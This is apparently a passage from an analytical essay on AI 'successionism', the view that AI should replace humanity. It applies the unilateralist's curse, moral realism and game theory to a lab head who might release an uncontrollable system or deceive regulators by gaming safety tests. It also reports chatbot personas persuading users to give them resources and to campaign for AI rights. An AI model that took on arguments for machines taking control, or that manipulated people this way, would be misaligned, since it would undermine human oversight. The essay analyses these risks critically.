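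None of the successionists quoted here announces such a plan. Sutton researches human-like intelligence at Keen Technologies, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. Vox reports that Verdon's company aims to build the world's most efficient computers. Both projects might bring succession closer, but people with no interest in succession do the same kinds of work for money or out of curiosity. Shiller and Sutton also oppose forcing replacement on people.

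A biologist at the symposium perhaps came closest, of anyone in Vox's article, to stating an intention. He wanted AI to work out how best to merge with humans, and then he wanted people to "take it off the leash" so that it could direct its own evolution. He expected only a select group of humans to make it through the transformation. He was proposing that people deliberately give up control. But he said this over drinks, and nothing in the article suggests that he was building such a system or could build one.

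Successionists may have more influence by opposing safeguards than by building anything themselves. According to Vox, they think it is wrong to restrain AIs, or even to align them with human values. A laboratory employee who believed this might put less effort into safety work, or argue against it, without planning to replace humanity. The head of the laboratory, who wanted a safe system, could then release one that nobody controls.

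A laboratory head who wanted machines to replace humanity would have good reasons to hide it from her staff, her investors and governments, so the lack of a public announcement is only limited reassurance. The evidence supports the claim that some people in AI approve of replacement, but not that any of them is secretly trying to cause it.

### How common these views are

Vox calls successionism highly influential, not a fringe view. At the symposium, its reporter met laboratory staff and people from think tanks that directly shape the American government's AI policy. But Faggella told the former member of Congress who spoke there that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with his view that AI should remain a tool.

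Teslo has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. But she thinks successionism is uncommon and that most people in her circles want humanity to survive. *Why I am not a successionist*, by contrast, reports the impression that a large fraction of people working on AI safety would endorse replacement by a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI.

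These are anecdotes, not surveys. An invitation-only meeting about successors to humanity will attract people who like the idea, and a newcomer to San Francisco will remember the remarks that shock her. "A large fraction" of a community could mean a tenth or a half. These impressions do not support the 1 per cent figure invented for the earlier examples, and we can learn very little from them about people who could order a release.

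Impressions of how common successionism is also differ because writers count different things. Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label makes support for replacing humanity look rarer than it is, because many people in Silicon Valley reject the idea that AI systems should displace us but still hope that "posthumans" will replace our biological species. They want these posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, perhaps merged with machines or uploaded to computers.

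Torres distinguishes a replacement view, in which posthumans should take humanity's place, from a coexistence view, in which both should survive. Torres considers coexistence implausible because posthumans would have no use for ordinary people, who would use up resources that posthumans wanted. Torres cites Altman, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive and has signed up to have his brain digitised when he dies. Torres also cites Amodei, who has written that digital minds might help humanity "transcend its physical limitations".

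Torres is right that counting only people who want AI systems to inherit the world would leave out those who want to become digital themselves. But the examples do not show that Altman or Amodei wants ordinary humans to disappear. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say so in public, and infers their disappearance from what posthumans would probably do. Someone who expects posthumans and humans to live together may be badly wrong, but that would be a factual mistake, like the first laboratory head's, and evidence might change her mind.

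People who hope to upload themselves also have a strong reason to want AI that obeys them, since an uncontrolled system could destroy them along with everyone else. They might still impose enormous losses on other people, so a count of dangerous builders should include some of them. But it would be misleading to assume they would behave like someone who is content for no human to survive in any form.

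### Whether the view spreads because it eases distress

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* tries to explain why successionism attracts people, whether or not it is true. Many AI developers know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic but keep making it more powerful, and they also want to think of themselves as good. The essay argues that this conflict is painful, and that ideas spread when they relieve it. Successionism relieves it by casting the developer as a hero on the right side of history, and by promising that the future will be good even without people.

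According to the essay, successionism eases this conflict by combining ideas that already appeal to people. Someone who believes humanity was right to extend moral concern beyond race and sex may find it natural to extend it to machines. Someone who dislikes how people treat animals and the environment may feel that humanity deserves to be replaced. The pressure should be strongest among people closest to AGI, according to the essay, but other ways of easing the conflict are more common, such as believing that it is better for "the good guys" to build AGI first.

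The essay offers no measurements, so its account is a plausible hypothesis rather than a finding. A commenter complained that it psychologises its opponents before answering their arguments, and said that someone could write a very similar essay about people who fear AI. The author replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the spread of AI pessimism. Even if successionism does comfort people, anyone who wants to reject Shiller's conclusion still has to find a premise to reject.

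But the hypothesis matters for what could restrain a successionist. Suppose a researcher came to welcome replacement mainly because she thought it inevitable and could not bear to dread it. If governments found a reliable way to stop AGI, she would no longer need that comfort and might go back to wanting people to survive. Her value offset would depend on a forecast, even though she sincerely described her view as a moral conviction. Another researcher might have reached the same view through Shiller's argument, and a way to stop AGI would give him no reason to change his mind.

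## Whether a difference in values can be a mistake

Evidence about what a step will do cannot remove a value offset. But if some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks, the offset could still be a mistake about what is good, and the original model of the curse might then describe the successionist.

### The argument that successionists are in error

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts, which hold regardless of what anyone believes or wants. A realist could argue that the model fits successionists because:

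1. There is a fact about how good or bad it would be for AI to replace humanity.
2. This fact is the same for everyone able to bring replacement about.
3. Successionists are trying to get it right.
4. People's moral judgements contain independent errors that average zero.

If all of this is true, the step has a true value, V*, and whoever is most eager to take it has probably overestimated that value. The curse would then cover moral mistakes as well as factual ones.

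In the formula with an offset, an actor's valuation is V + b + e, where V is the value of the step for human welfare. Suppose the machines' lives or intelligence do in fact have value too, and this adds m to the value of the step. The true value is then V* = V + m, and an actor with offset b makes a moral error of b − m. The table applies this to the earlier example, where V was −3, the successionist's offset was +5 and her critics had no offset.

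| Value the moral facts add (m) | True value (V*) | Successionist's moral error | Critics' moral error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | +5 | 0 |
| +2 | −1 | +3 | −2 |
| +5 | +2 | 0 | −5 |

If realism is true, then, an offset can be a mistake, but we can't infer from realism alone whose mistake it is. If m is +2, both sides are wrong, but the critics still reach the right decision. If m is +5, the successionist is right.

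Many people think we have special duties to our own, so it may seem doubtful that the moral facts are the same for every actor. A parent should arguably put her own child first, so two parents can have different duties. Perhaps people should likewise put humanity first, but every laboratory head is human, so they would all have that duty and still share a common value. Special duties to a family or a country would be a bigger problem for the argument.

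### If there are no moral facts

Anti-realists reject the first claim. Some think moral judgements express attitudes and don't describe anything, so calling replacement good is more like cheering for it than forecasting its results. Others think moral claims can be true, but only relative to the values of a person or a society, so the successionist and her critics could both be right by their own values. On either view there is no shared V* for her to overestimate, and she resembles the buyer of antique chairs, who pays more than anyone else because she likes them more.

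Realists can point out that people argue about morality as if there were something to get right, and that most of us think abolishing slavery corrected a mistake. Anti-realists can answer that some moral disagreements seem to survive any amount of shared evidence, and that nobody has explained how we would detect a moral fact. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, so it would be unwise to rely on a policy that works only if realism is true.

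Under anti-realism, a successionist can still be criticized if her attitudes depend on false beliefs or conflict with one another. Her critics can also oppose a release because of their own values, but neither side can say that the other has got the moral facts wrong. Shiller, for example, called attachment to our species a bias, but without moral facts he would have to show that it conflicts with other things people care about.

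### Being wrong about one's own values

On a view between these two, a person's values depend on what she would endorse if she knew the relevant facts and thought carefully about them. She can therefore be wrong about her own values. A successionist might believe that she values intelligence above everything else, then imagine a galaxy of brilliant machines solving pointless puzzles and find that she doesn't care about it.

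But two people can both reflect well and still disagree. Suppose the successionist currently values a release at +2 and a critic values it at −3. After ideal reflection, the successionist would value it at +1 and the critic at −2. Their mistakes about their own values account for 2 of the 5 units between them. The other 3 would remain, and the successionist would still release the system.

If everyone would reach the same answer after reflection, there would be a common value even without moral facts. People have enough in common that this might happen for some questions, but nobody knows whether they would agree on whether machines should succeed humanity.

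Even if the actors' values never converge, whoever acts has probably overestimated how much she would endorse the step. Suppose five actors each estimate how much they would endorse it, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, with real differences in values and errors contributing equally to the variance. The highest estimate is on average 1.16 above the mean, of which 0.58 comes from a real difference in values and 0.58 from the actor's error about her own. An observer could therefore expect her to have some regrets. But she could not learn of her mistake from the others' restraint, because each of them was estimating only what they themselves would endorse.

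### Whether the common good includes machines

The original model describes people who act for the common good. This does not seem to exclude successionists by definition, because Bostrom and colleagues define the common good broadly in the first note to the working paper. It depends partly on the wellbeing of all persons and "other morally significant individuals". They do not assume that we should simply add this wellbeing up, since its distribution may matter. They also allow that an initiative might have value apart from anyone's wellbeing.

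A successionist who believes that AI systems can be morally significant can therefore claim to act for the common good as the paper defines it. People who do not want humanity replaced also take that belief seriously. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) warn that we might create unaligned systems that threaten humanity, or mistreat AI systems that deserve moral consideration. They argue that if we create systems that deserve such consideration, it would be extremely hard to avoid both dangers.

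In the earlier example, a release harmed a hundred people but raised total welfare by creating a thousand machines. A critic could agree that the machines count and still deny that the release serves the common good, because all the losses fall on people who never agreed to them. The definition permits this objection because it allows distribution to matter.

This definition of the common good allows for value apart from wellbeing, so it could even help an unconditional successionist, who might say that the spread of intelligence is good in itself. But it also includes human wellbeing, so someone who gave human losses no weight would not be acting for the common good. If some machines are morally significant, neither would a critic who gave those machines' welfare no weight.

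The human-centred majority could therefore be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the view that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they call embarrassing. The majority was wrong about astronomy then, and a majority can presumably be just as wrong about morality.

The essay in Forethought's newsletter argues that AIs able to reflect on philosophy would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly, and less likely to make terrible moral errors. If so, people who insist on keeping control may be overrating their own judgement.

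To act on this argument, people would need to tell an AI that reasons well about morality from one that is merely persuasive. An AI's success in changing our minds would be poor evidence that it was right. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* warns against confusing persuasiveness with good moral reasoning, and points out that some chatbot personas already persuade people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, without having made much progress in moral philosophy.

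### Treating succession as an open question

The realist's argument also assumes that successionists are trying to get the moral facts right. A successionist who wants whatever is truly good, and believes that replacement is, would stop if convinced that replacement was morally wrong. One who just wants machines to flourish might carry on even then. Only someone who would stop is estimating V*, and successionists may find it hard to tell which kind they are.

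Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, treats the matter as a question to investigate. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), he asks which AIs people should be happy to see flourish even if those AIs aren't trying to do what people want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a future under a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

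Christiano guessed that good but unaligned successors could recover about 25 per cent of the value that people would lose by failing to build aligned AI. He thought further reflection might reduce this figure to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. With a range that wide, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident enough to release a system on these grounds. Christiano regarded good successors as a plausible fallback and spent most of his time on alignment.

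*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* summarises Christiano's main claims. He says an AI can deserve moral concern because it can suffer, even if we shouldn't want it to achieve its aims. For example, a machine that suffered but had cruel aims would deserve kindness but make a terrible ruler. He says the comparison of AIs to children, which Sutton also uses, is imperfect, and suggests comparing powerful AIs to powerful corporations that are mostly indifferent to people in general.

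He also imagines simulating the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then showing its members the real world and giving them control of it. He calls this strategy implausible, but it illustrates how a successor could be good without being aligned. The simulated people would not be trying to do what we wanted, but might care about many of the same things. The idea also draws on the golden rule, because in their position we would want our creators to do the same for us.

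If the laboratory heads all reasoned like Christiano and were trying to answer the same moral question, the curse could describe them well. The one who most overrated her own system as a successor would be the first to give it control. But she would regard her enthusiasm as an estimate, and further thought could change it.

### When it pays to think further before acting

The result in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that refining one's values pays on average comes from a model by the philosophers Alex London and Aydin Mohseni. It begins with someone who describes her best option only in broad terms, such as "release the system". She refines it by separating two versions that she had not considered before. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she would then give them, and let q be the probability that the broad option would have turned out to be the first version. Before refining it, she values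 the option at the average she expects:

U = E[qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂]

Afterwards she can choose whichever version is better. This improves her expected result, because the larger of two unequal numbers is greater than any average of them with positive weights.

Suppose the successionist values a release at +2. Her broad plan could lead to either of two versions, which she thinks are equally likely. Machines would either take control of everything at once or spread elsewhere and leave people in charge of the Earth. She expects reflection to show that one version is worth +5 to her and the other −1, but she doesn't yet know which. If she reflects before acting, she can choose the version worth +5 instead of accepting an expected value of +2, so reflection is worth 3 units to her.

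This gain comes from choosing a better way to release the system, not from deciding against release. The proof assumes that her current valuation equals the average of what she expects it to be after reflection, so she cannot already expect to like the release less. She might find every version worse than doing nothing and stop, but her critics cannot conclude from the theorem that she will.

The proof also requires her to think the two versions might differ in value. A successionist who was certain that no further distinction could matter would not meet this condition and would gain nothing by reflecting. If she thought there was a 1 per cent chance of the difference in the example, reflection would be worth only 0.03 units.

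The basic theorem assumes that reflection carries no penalty, but a successionist planning a secret release might fear that somebody would stop her if she waited. If she put the chance of this at 5 per cent, she would gain by waiting only if she thought the chance that the versions differed in this way was above about 3.5 per cent. When London and Mohseni add a fixed penalty for reflection and diminishing returns, they get a similar rule: a person should keep refining while the benefit of the next step exceeds the penalty, and should not start if even the first step isn't worth it.

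Such certainty seems hard to justify for a plan as vague as replacing humanity. Even someone who cares only about intelligence has to decide what counts as intelligence, and whether a million copies of one mind are as good as a million different ones. But the theorem uses whatever probabilities the actor already has, so it cannot show that a confident successionist is too confident. It also concerns people who are making their existing values more precise. If a successionist's values really favour replacement, making them more precise may not change her decision.

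London and Mohseni use the example of an arborist and a baker to illustrate how people with conflicting aims can gain from a deal. Both claim a rare orange, then realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. In London and Mohseni's bargaining model, the gains are largest when the two sides care about opposite parts of what they are dividing. A successionist who wanted machines to flourish and a critic who wanted people to keep the Earth might reach a similar deal.

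In that model, both sides do equally badly if they fail to agree. But a laboratory head who can release her system alone would do very well without an agreement, so she has much less reason to bargain. If she specifically wants people gone, there may be nothing to trade.

### When people make the same moral mistake

The realist's last claim, that moral errors are independent, seems the least plausible. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real actors are likely to have different starting beliefs and information that is not independent, and say that including this would make their calculation far more complicated. Independence seems even less likely for moral judgements, because people learn many of them from the same families, teachers and books.

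Successionists also share arguments. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* lists several, including that machines are our children and that their triumph is inevitable. It adds that AI systems now spread softer versions, such as talk of partnership with humans or claims that AIs deserve moral concern. If builders discuss the future with the same few chatbots, their errors could become even more alike.

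As with factual errors, a group is less likely to include anyone who makes a moral error if its members tend to make the same ones. But if ten successionists judge a false moral argument identically, either none of them accepts it or all ten do, and if all ten do, none can correct the others. Adding more successionists who judge the same way would not increase the risk that anyone accepts the argument, and its quality would matter much more than their number.

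Agreement is also weaker evidence when people share errors. If the errors in n judgements have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the average of those judgements is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty people who learned their ethics from the same sources are equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and ninety-nine are equivalent to only 1.98.

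This applies to the critics too. Evolution has presumably given most people an attachment to their own kind, and all of us would have something to lose. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay that builds on Christiano's, suggests that many people dismiss the value of unaligned AI because they picture a machine that only wants to make paperclips. Its evidence, a Twitter poll by its author, is weak, and people can be right for a poor reason. But if that picture has influenced most critics, their number adds little to their case.

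But successionists do not all make the same argument. A comment on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* points out that someone could want to replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's AI models, without wanting to maximise any single quantity such as entropy or intelligence. Shiller, Faggella, Verdon and Sutton also start from quite different ideas. Suppose twenty successionists were split equally among four schools, and each school's members shared all their errors with each other but none with the other schools. The twenty would then count as four independent judges. But the schools might agree only that something should replace humanity. For example, Faggella would presumably reject a successor that felt nothing, however much energy it captured.

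In the discussion below *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, its author argues that questions about value and the far future are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any answer. He thinks many people therefore settle on values that fit what they already believe, and that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes. But critics of successionism can choose convenient values just as easily, because the questions are equally hard for them.

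Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility that the mavericks who defied authority and advanced science were in effect making one shared bet on innovation, which happened to succeed. Laboratory heads who all accepted the same moral argument for replacing humanity would also be making a single bet, and one release could be enough to lose it.

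## Shared evidence and deference to other people's judgement

Under the principle of conformity, actors who care about the common good should reduce how often they take or block a step alone by just enough to cancel the curse. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to do this. In collective deliberation, the actors share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. In epistemic deference, each actor adjusts her estimate because others judge differently. In moral deference, she keeps her opinion but lets the group, a law or a vote decide.

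Deliberation and epistemic deference work by changing what an actor believes, so either might have stopped the first laboratory head. It is less clear how they could have stopped the second, who had the facts right.

### Pooling evidence when the goal is shared

In the original model, there is a 57.8 per cent chance that at least one of five actors will take a step with V* = −1. If the five average their estimates and act only when the average is above zero, the chance falls to 1.3 per cent, because independent errors largely cancel out. The group also misses few good steps, wrongly holding back 1.3 per cent of the time when V* = +1.

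Bostrom and his co-authors point out some practical obstacles. Communication takes time, and the actors may not know who else could take the step. Sharing the evidence can also be the dangerous step itself. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. They could hardly consult every other laboratory able to make it without revealing the secret. AI laboratories would have the same problem if the evidence that a system was dangerous also helped others to build it.

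People often still disagree after sharing everything they can. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people would not, under certain conditions.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann proved that if people start with the same prior, each update correctly on the evidence they see, and have common knowledge of their new probabilities for some claim, those probabilities must be equal. Having the same prior means they would assign the same probabilities if they had no evidence. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the new probabilities, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

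For example, two laboratory heads both start by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that people could control a new system, and each runs an independent test. The first head's test is right 80 per cent of the time and suggests that people could control the system, so the first head now puts the chance at 80 per cent. The second head's test is right 90 per cent of the time and suggests that they could not, so the second head puts it at 10 per cent. If they share these figures and know how accurate each other's tests are, each can work out what the other found. The odds of 4 to 1 in favour and 9 to 1 against combine to 4 to 9 in favour, so both heads end up at about 31 per cent without exchanging any data.

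Bostrom and colleagues mention some doubt about whether this result matters in practice. People may start with different priors, it is hard to make everyone's honest probabilities common knowledge, and people only approximate ideal reasoners. But the theorem gives actors who share a goal a reason to worry when they disagree, because either their priors differ or someone has made a mistake or lacks information that someone else has.

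### Agreeing about the facts and still wanting different things

The theorem applies to people's probability estimates, not to their preferences. Suppose the first head values a release at +1 if people keep control and −10 if they lose it. She will release the system only if she thinks the chance of losing control is below about 9 per cent. The second head values a release at +5 if people lose control and −2 if they keep it, since they might then ban such systems. She will release hers only if she thinks the chance is above about 29 per cent.

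| Agreed chance that people lose control | Value of release to the first head | Value of release to the second head |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.45 | −1.65 |
| 20% | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | −8.9 | +4.3 |

If both heads put the chance that nobody can control the system at 20 per cent, neither releases it. If they then share evidence that raises the figure to 90 per cent, they still agree completely about the facts, but the second head, who wants machines to succeed humanity, now releases it. A colleague who tried to stop her by proving that nobody could control the system would cause her to release it.

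A moral realist could apply the theorem to moral claims as well, but only if the two heads had started with the same prior for claims such as "the spread of intelligence is good in itself". If their dispute is about basic values, they probably started with different priors.

### Advice from someone with a different aim

Deliberation also depends on people telling the truth. Actors who share a goal have no reason to mislead one another, but a successionist might have a strong reason to mislead others. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from an expert whose goals differ from the listener's.

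Suppose a laboratory head knows how much freedom her AI system could have without endangering people, on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator does not know, and thinks every value equally likely. The regulator wants to allow exactly the safe amount, while the head wants b more. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the amount allowed and the amount it wants. The head can say whatever she likes without penalty, and the regulator cannot check it.

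If the regulator believed whatever exact figure the head reported, the head would add b to the true figure. The regulator would learn to subtract b, and the head would then have a reason to add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, an expert like the head in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth.

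The size of the gap, b, determines how many intervals are possible. Once the regulator knows the interval, the best choice is its midpoint. If the true value lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the head must be indifferent between their midpoints, or she would misreport values close to the boundary. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. N intervals therefore fit between 0 and 1 only if

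2bN(N − 1) < 1

| Gap between the two aims (b) | Most messages the regulator can tell apart | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0–0.02 up to 0.74–1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 |
| 0.25 or more | none | 0–1 |

With a gap of 0.05, the head can in effect say "low", "medium" or "high", and the regulator responds by allowing about 0.07, 0.3 or 0.73. If the true value is 0.45, she would like 0.5. She truthfully says "medium" because 0.3 is closer to 0.5 than the 0.73 she would get by saying "high". She has no reason to exaggerate when the messages are this vague, because she would overshoot what she wants. Once the gap reaches 0.25, no message can work this way, and the regulator learns nothing by asking.

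A successionist who wanted her system to have complete freedom, whatever the danger to people, would always say it was safe, so other people could not rely on her assurance even when it was true.

Honest laboratory heads may suffer too if the regulator cannot tell who is a successionist. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a version of Morgan and Stocken's model in which the listener is unsure of the expert's bias. An expert who fully shares the listener's aim can reveal the exact value when it is low enough, but not when it is high. A regulator could believe a head who said that her system needed tight restrictions, since a successionist would not want to say that. But the regulator could not tell a head who honestly reported that her system was safe from a successionist who said the same.

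But Blume and colleagues also show that some communication becomes possible with gaps between 0.25 and 0.5 if random errors occasionally garble messages. When the regulator hears "low", it cannot be sure the head sent that message, so it allows a bit more, which gives the head less reason to exaggerate.

Experiments also suggest that experts often reveal more than theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, note this pattern among human subjects and found a stronger one among AI models. They told eight models the true value, the gap and the payoffs, then asked for a message to the listener. The models mostly reported the true value plus the gap, so anyone who knew the gap could subtract it to recover the true value. Excluding one model that often broke the required format, the messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the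 theory allows when the gap was 0.12.

This helps little when a successionist hides her views, because a regulator who does not know the gap cannot correct for it. People playing for small sums may also be more honest than someone who thinks the future of intelligence depends on her answer.

The same problem affects advice from critics to successionists. If a critic would say that machines feel nothing whether or not it was true, his saying so gives a successionist no reason to believe it. If she knows that he wants people to survive either way, she will discount his arguments about consciousness, even if he is right.

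### Evidence that others can check

Crawford and Sobel's result depends on the listener being unable to verify the message. If the head can let the regulator's staff repeat her tests, their difference in aims no longer matters for those results. Likewise, a critic who wants to convince a successionist that a system is unconscious can publish a method that the successionist can apply on her own.

Checkable evidence can inform a regulator even if the head of a laboratory is free to withhold it. Suppose the regulator knows that every laboratory has run the same test and could prove its result. The laboratory with the best result has a reason to show it. The regulator will then think worse of those that stay silent, which gives the laboratory with the next best result a reason to show its own. This continues until only the laboratories with the worst results have anything to gain from silence.

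This reasoning fails if the regulator does not know which tests a laboratory has run. A successionist could avoid tests that might embarrass her, run many and report only the favourable results, or train the system to pass. Requiring specific tests and having outside staff run them would make this harder. Penalties for false statements would also help, by giving her a reason not to lie.

Even perfect verification only provides information about the AI system. It can stop a successionist from deceiving other people about what her AI will do, which is valuable if they have some power to prevent its release. If they have no such power, verification does not give her a reason to hold back.

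### Reasoning from the decisive case

Epistemic deference can work even if the actors never speak to one another. An actor's choice makes a difference only if nobody else would take the step, since otherwise it happens whatever she does. She should therefore assume that everyone else has held back, and base her decision on what that would imply.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make people in one example. The prior distribution for V*, the step's true value, is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in each actor's estimate have the same distribution. A lone actor should take the step if her estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above about 1.

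If V* = −1, four actors who use a threshold of zero take the step 49.9 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent if they use a threshold of 1. But the higher threshold also makes them more likely to miss a good step. If V* = +1, they miss it about 6 per cent of the time, whereas with a threshold of zero they would hardly ever miss it.

A simpler example shows why each actor cannot just assume that the others know best. Suppose a step is equally likely to be good or bad, and mistakes in either direction are equally harmful. Fifteen actors each receive a private signal that is right 75 per cent of the time, and one of them sees that hers is favourable. If the other fourteen would all act on favourable signals, her decision matters only if they all received unfavourable ones. In that case, the chance that the step is good is less than one in a million, so she should hold back.

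But the other fourteen can reason in the same way. If they all hold back regardless of their signals, she learns nothing about the step from their inaction. Her only evidence is then her own signal, which makes the step 75 per cent likely to be good, so she should act.

Actors can avoid this problem by acting on a favourable signal only some of the time. In equilibrium, each does so with a probability of about 15 per cent. The others' restraint is then just enough evidence to offset an actor's own favourable signal, so she is indifferent between acting and holding back.

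| How the fifteen decide | Chance that they take a bad step | Chance that they miss a good step |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own signal | 98.7% | almost 0 |
| Each acts on a favourable signal about 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| They pool their signals | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Reasoning from the decisive case removes the worst feature of the curse, which is that adding more actors makes a bad step almost certain. In this example, the chance of a bad step stays between 42 and 44 per cent for any number of actors above one. That is still much higher than the 1.7 per cent when actors share their evidence, so those who can share it safely should do that instead.

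The method is also demanding, because people need a rough idea of how many others could act, how accurate everyone's evidence is and how the others are reasoning. Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that the method would usually be feasible.

### Whether people reason this way

Juries offer a way to test this. If a conviction requires a unanimous vote, each juror can block it, so a juror's vote to convict matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror whose evidence points to innocence should therefore consider what evidence would lead all the others to convict. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer predicted that such jurors would sometimes vote to convict against their own evidence, and that juries could therefore convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under majority rule.

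Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this with groups of three and six. Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their private information pointed to innocence. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the prediction. Individuals seem to have roughly followed the theory, while random errors in their votes changed the group results.

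Later work is consistent with this. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and found that people vote strategically, though generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) made the setting more realistic by not telling subjects how reliable their information was, and the subjects still voted strategically.

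Some people can therefore reason on the assumption that their own vote is decisive, so Bostrom and colleagues' doubts seem slightly too pessimistic. But the experimenters gave every juror the same aim, so these results are weak evidence about groups whose members want different things.

### When other people's restraint is uninformative

Suppose an actor thinks a step is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1 to her. A colleague who shares her goal, and whose estimates of the step's value are typically off by 1, decides against it. This one refusal should raise her probability that the step is worth −1 from 50 to 97 per cent, because the colleague would almost certainly have favoured a step worth +2.

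Now suppose she is a successionist with a value offset of +5, and everyone else cares only about human welfare. The step is still worth either +2 or −1 to her, but it is worth −3 or −6 to them, so they would refuse in either case. She already knows the step would be bad for people, so she learns little from their refusals. If twenty of them refuse, her probability that the step is worth −1 to her rises only from 50 to 50.7 per cent.

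Other people's restraint can even encourage the second head in the earlier example, who wanted to release her system only if people were likely to lose control of it. Suppose she starts by putting that chance at 50 per cent. Three other heads then refuse to release similar systems because independent tests, each right 75 per cent of the time, predicted that people would lose control. She should now put the chance at about 96 per cent, so their refusals are strong evidence that releasing her system would achieve what she wants.

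*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) describes a similar reversal in elections. It shows that a less informed voter who is indifferent between two candidates should abstain, even if voting is no burden to her. Her vote matters only when the result is very close, and abstaining leaves the decision to informed voters who want the same thing.

Kim and Fey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences*, dropped the assumption that all voters want the same thing. In their model, one group of voters wants the candidate who matches the true state of the world, and a smaller group wants the other one. A close result could mean that informed voters know something, or just that they have opposite aims. Uninformed members of the larger group should still abstain when indifferent, because most informed voters are on their side. In the same situation, uninformed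 members of the smaller group should vote, because abstaining would help their opponents. In large elections, up to two thirds of the electorate may then be unhappy with the result.

A successionist among ordinary laboratory heads resembles a member of the smaller of Kim and Fey's two groups of voters. The comparison is loose, because a voter needs many others to vote with her, but a unilateralist can act alone. The two groups of voters also want exactly opposite things, whereas successionists and their critics would both regret a release that destroyed people and machines alike.

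If everyone who shares the goal becomes more cautious, the risk from successionists remains. In the earlier example of a hundred actors who each had a 1 per cent chance of being a successionist, someone acted 67.3 per cent of the time. If all the non-successionists always held back, someone would still act 62.5 per cent of the time.

### Disagreement between people with different basic values

A critic might reply that a successionist should take the disagreement itself seriously. If many thoughtful people have considered the question and concluded that machines should not replace humanity, she may have made a moral mistake.

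In a 2007 paper, the philosopher Adam Elga treated two people as "epistemic peers" on a question if each would think, before learning the other's answer, that they were equally likely to be right in a disagreement. He argued that you should give a peer's answer as much weight as your own. If two friends watch a horse race from equally good seats and disagree about which horse won, neither should just assume that the other made the mistake.

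Elga thought disputes like the one about abortion were different because two people on opposite sides usually also disagree about many related questions, such as whether humans have souls. Each already thinks the other is wrong about most of these, so neither regards the other as equally likely to be right about abortion. A successionist may likewise disagree with her critics about whether loyalty to one's species is a prejudice, what makes a life valuable and whether descendants have to be biological.

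Katia Vavova took this further in a 2014 paper on moral disagreement, arguing that you need some common ground with someone to judge how reliable they are without assuming that you are right. The deeper a moral disagreement goes, the less common ground remains, and the less reason it gives you to doubt yourself. On this view, a successionist whose basic values are completely different from other people's can reasonably be less troubled by their opposition than one who shares most of their values.

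Few of us would become less confident that torture is wrong after meeting someone who valued nothing but pain. This suggests that we have less reason to defer to people whose values are very different from ours, although it seems too convenient that the most extreme people should then have the least reason to listen to others. Critics can use the same reasoning to dismiss successionists, so it favours neither side.

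Most successionists probably have much in common with their critics. Shiller's argument for replacement starts from a concern for well-being that nearly everybody shares, and he could accept many philosophers as peers in judging whether his conclusion follows. Someone who values the capture of energy for its own sake has less in common with those philosophers. Either could still accept critics as peers on factual questions, such as whether a particular system has experiences.

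### What could change each kind of successionist's mind

Deliberation and deference are most promising for conditional successionists. Suppose one of them values a release at +5 if the machines are conscious and −3 if they are not, so she will go ahead only if she thinks the chance that they are conscious is above 37.5 per cent. Her current estimate is 60 per cent. If an independent assessment that is right 70 per cent of the time finds that they are not conscious, her estimate falls to 39 per cent and she would still go ahead. A second independent assessment with the same reliability and result lowers it to 22 per cent, so she decides against the release.

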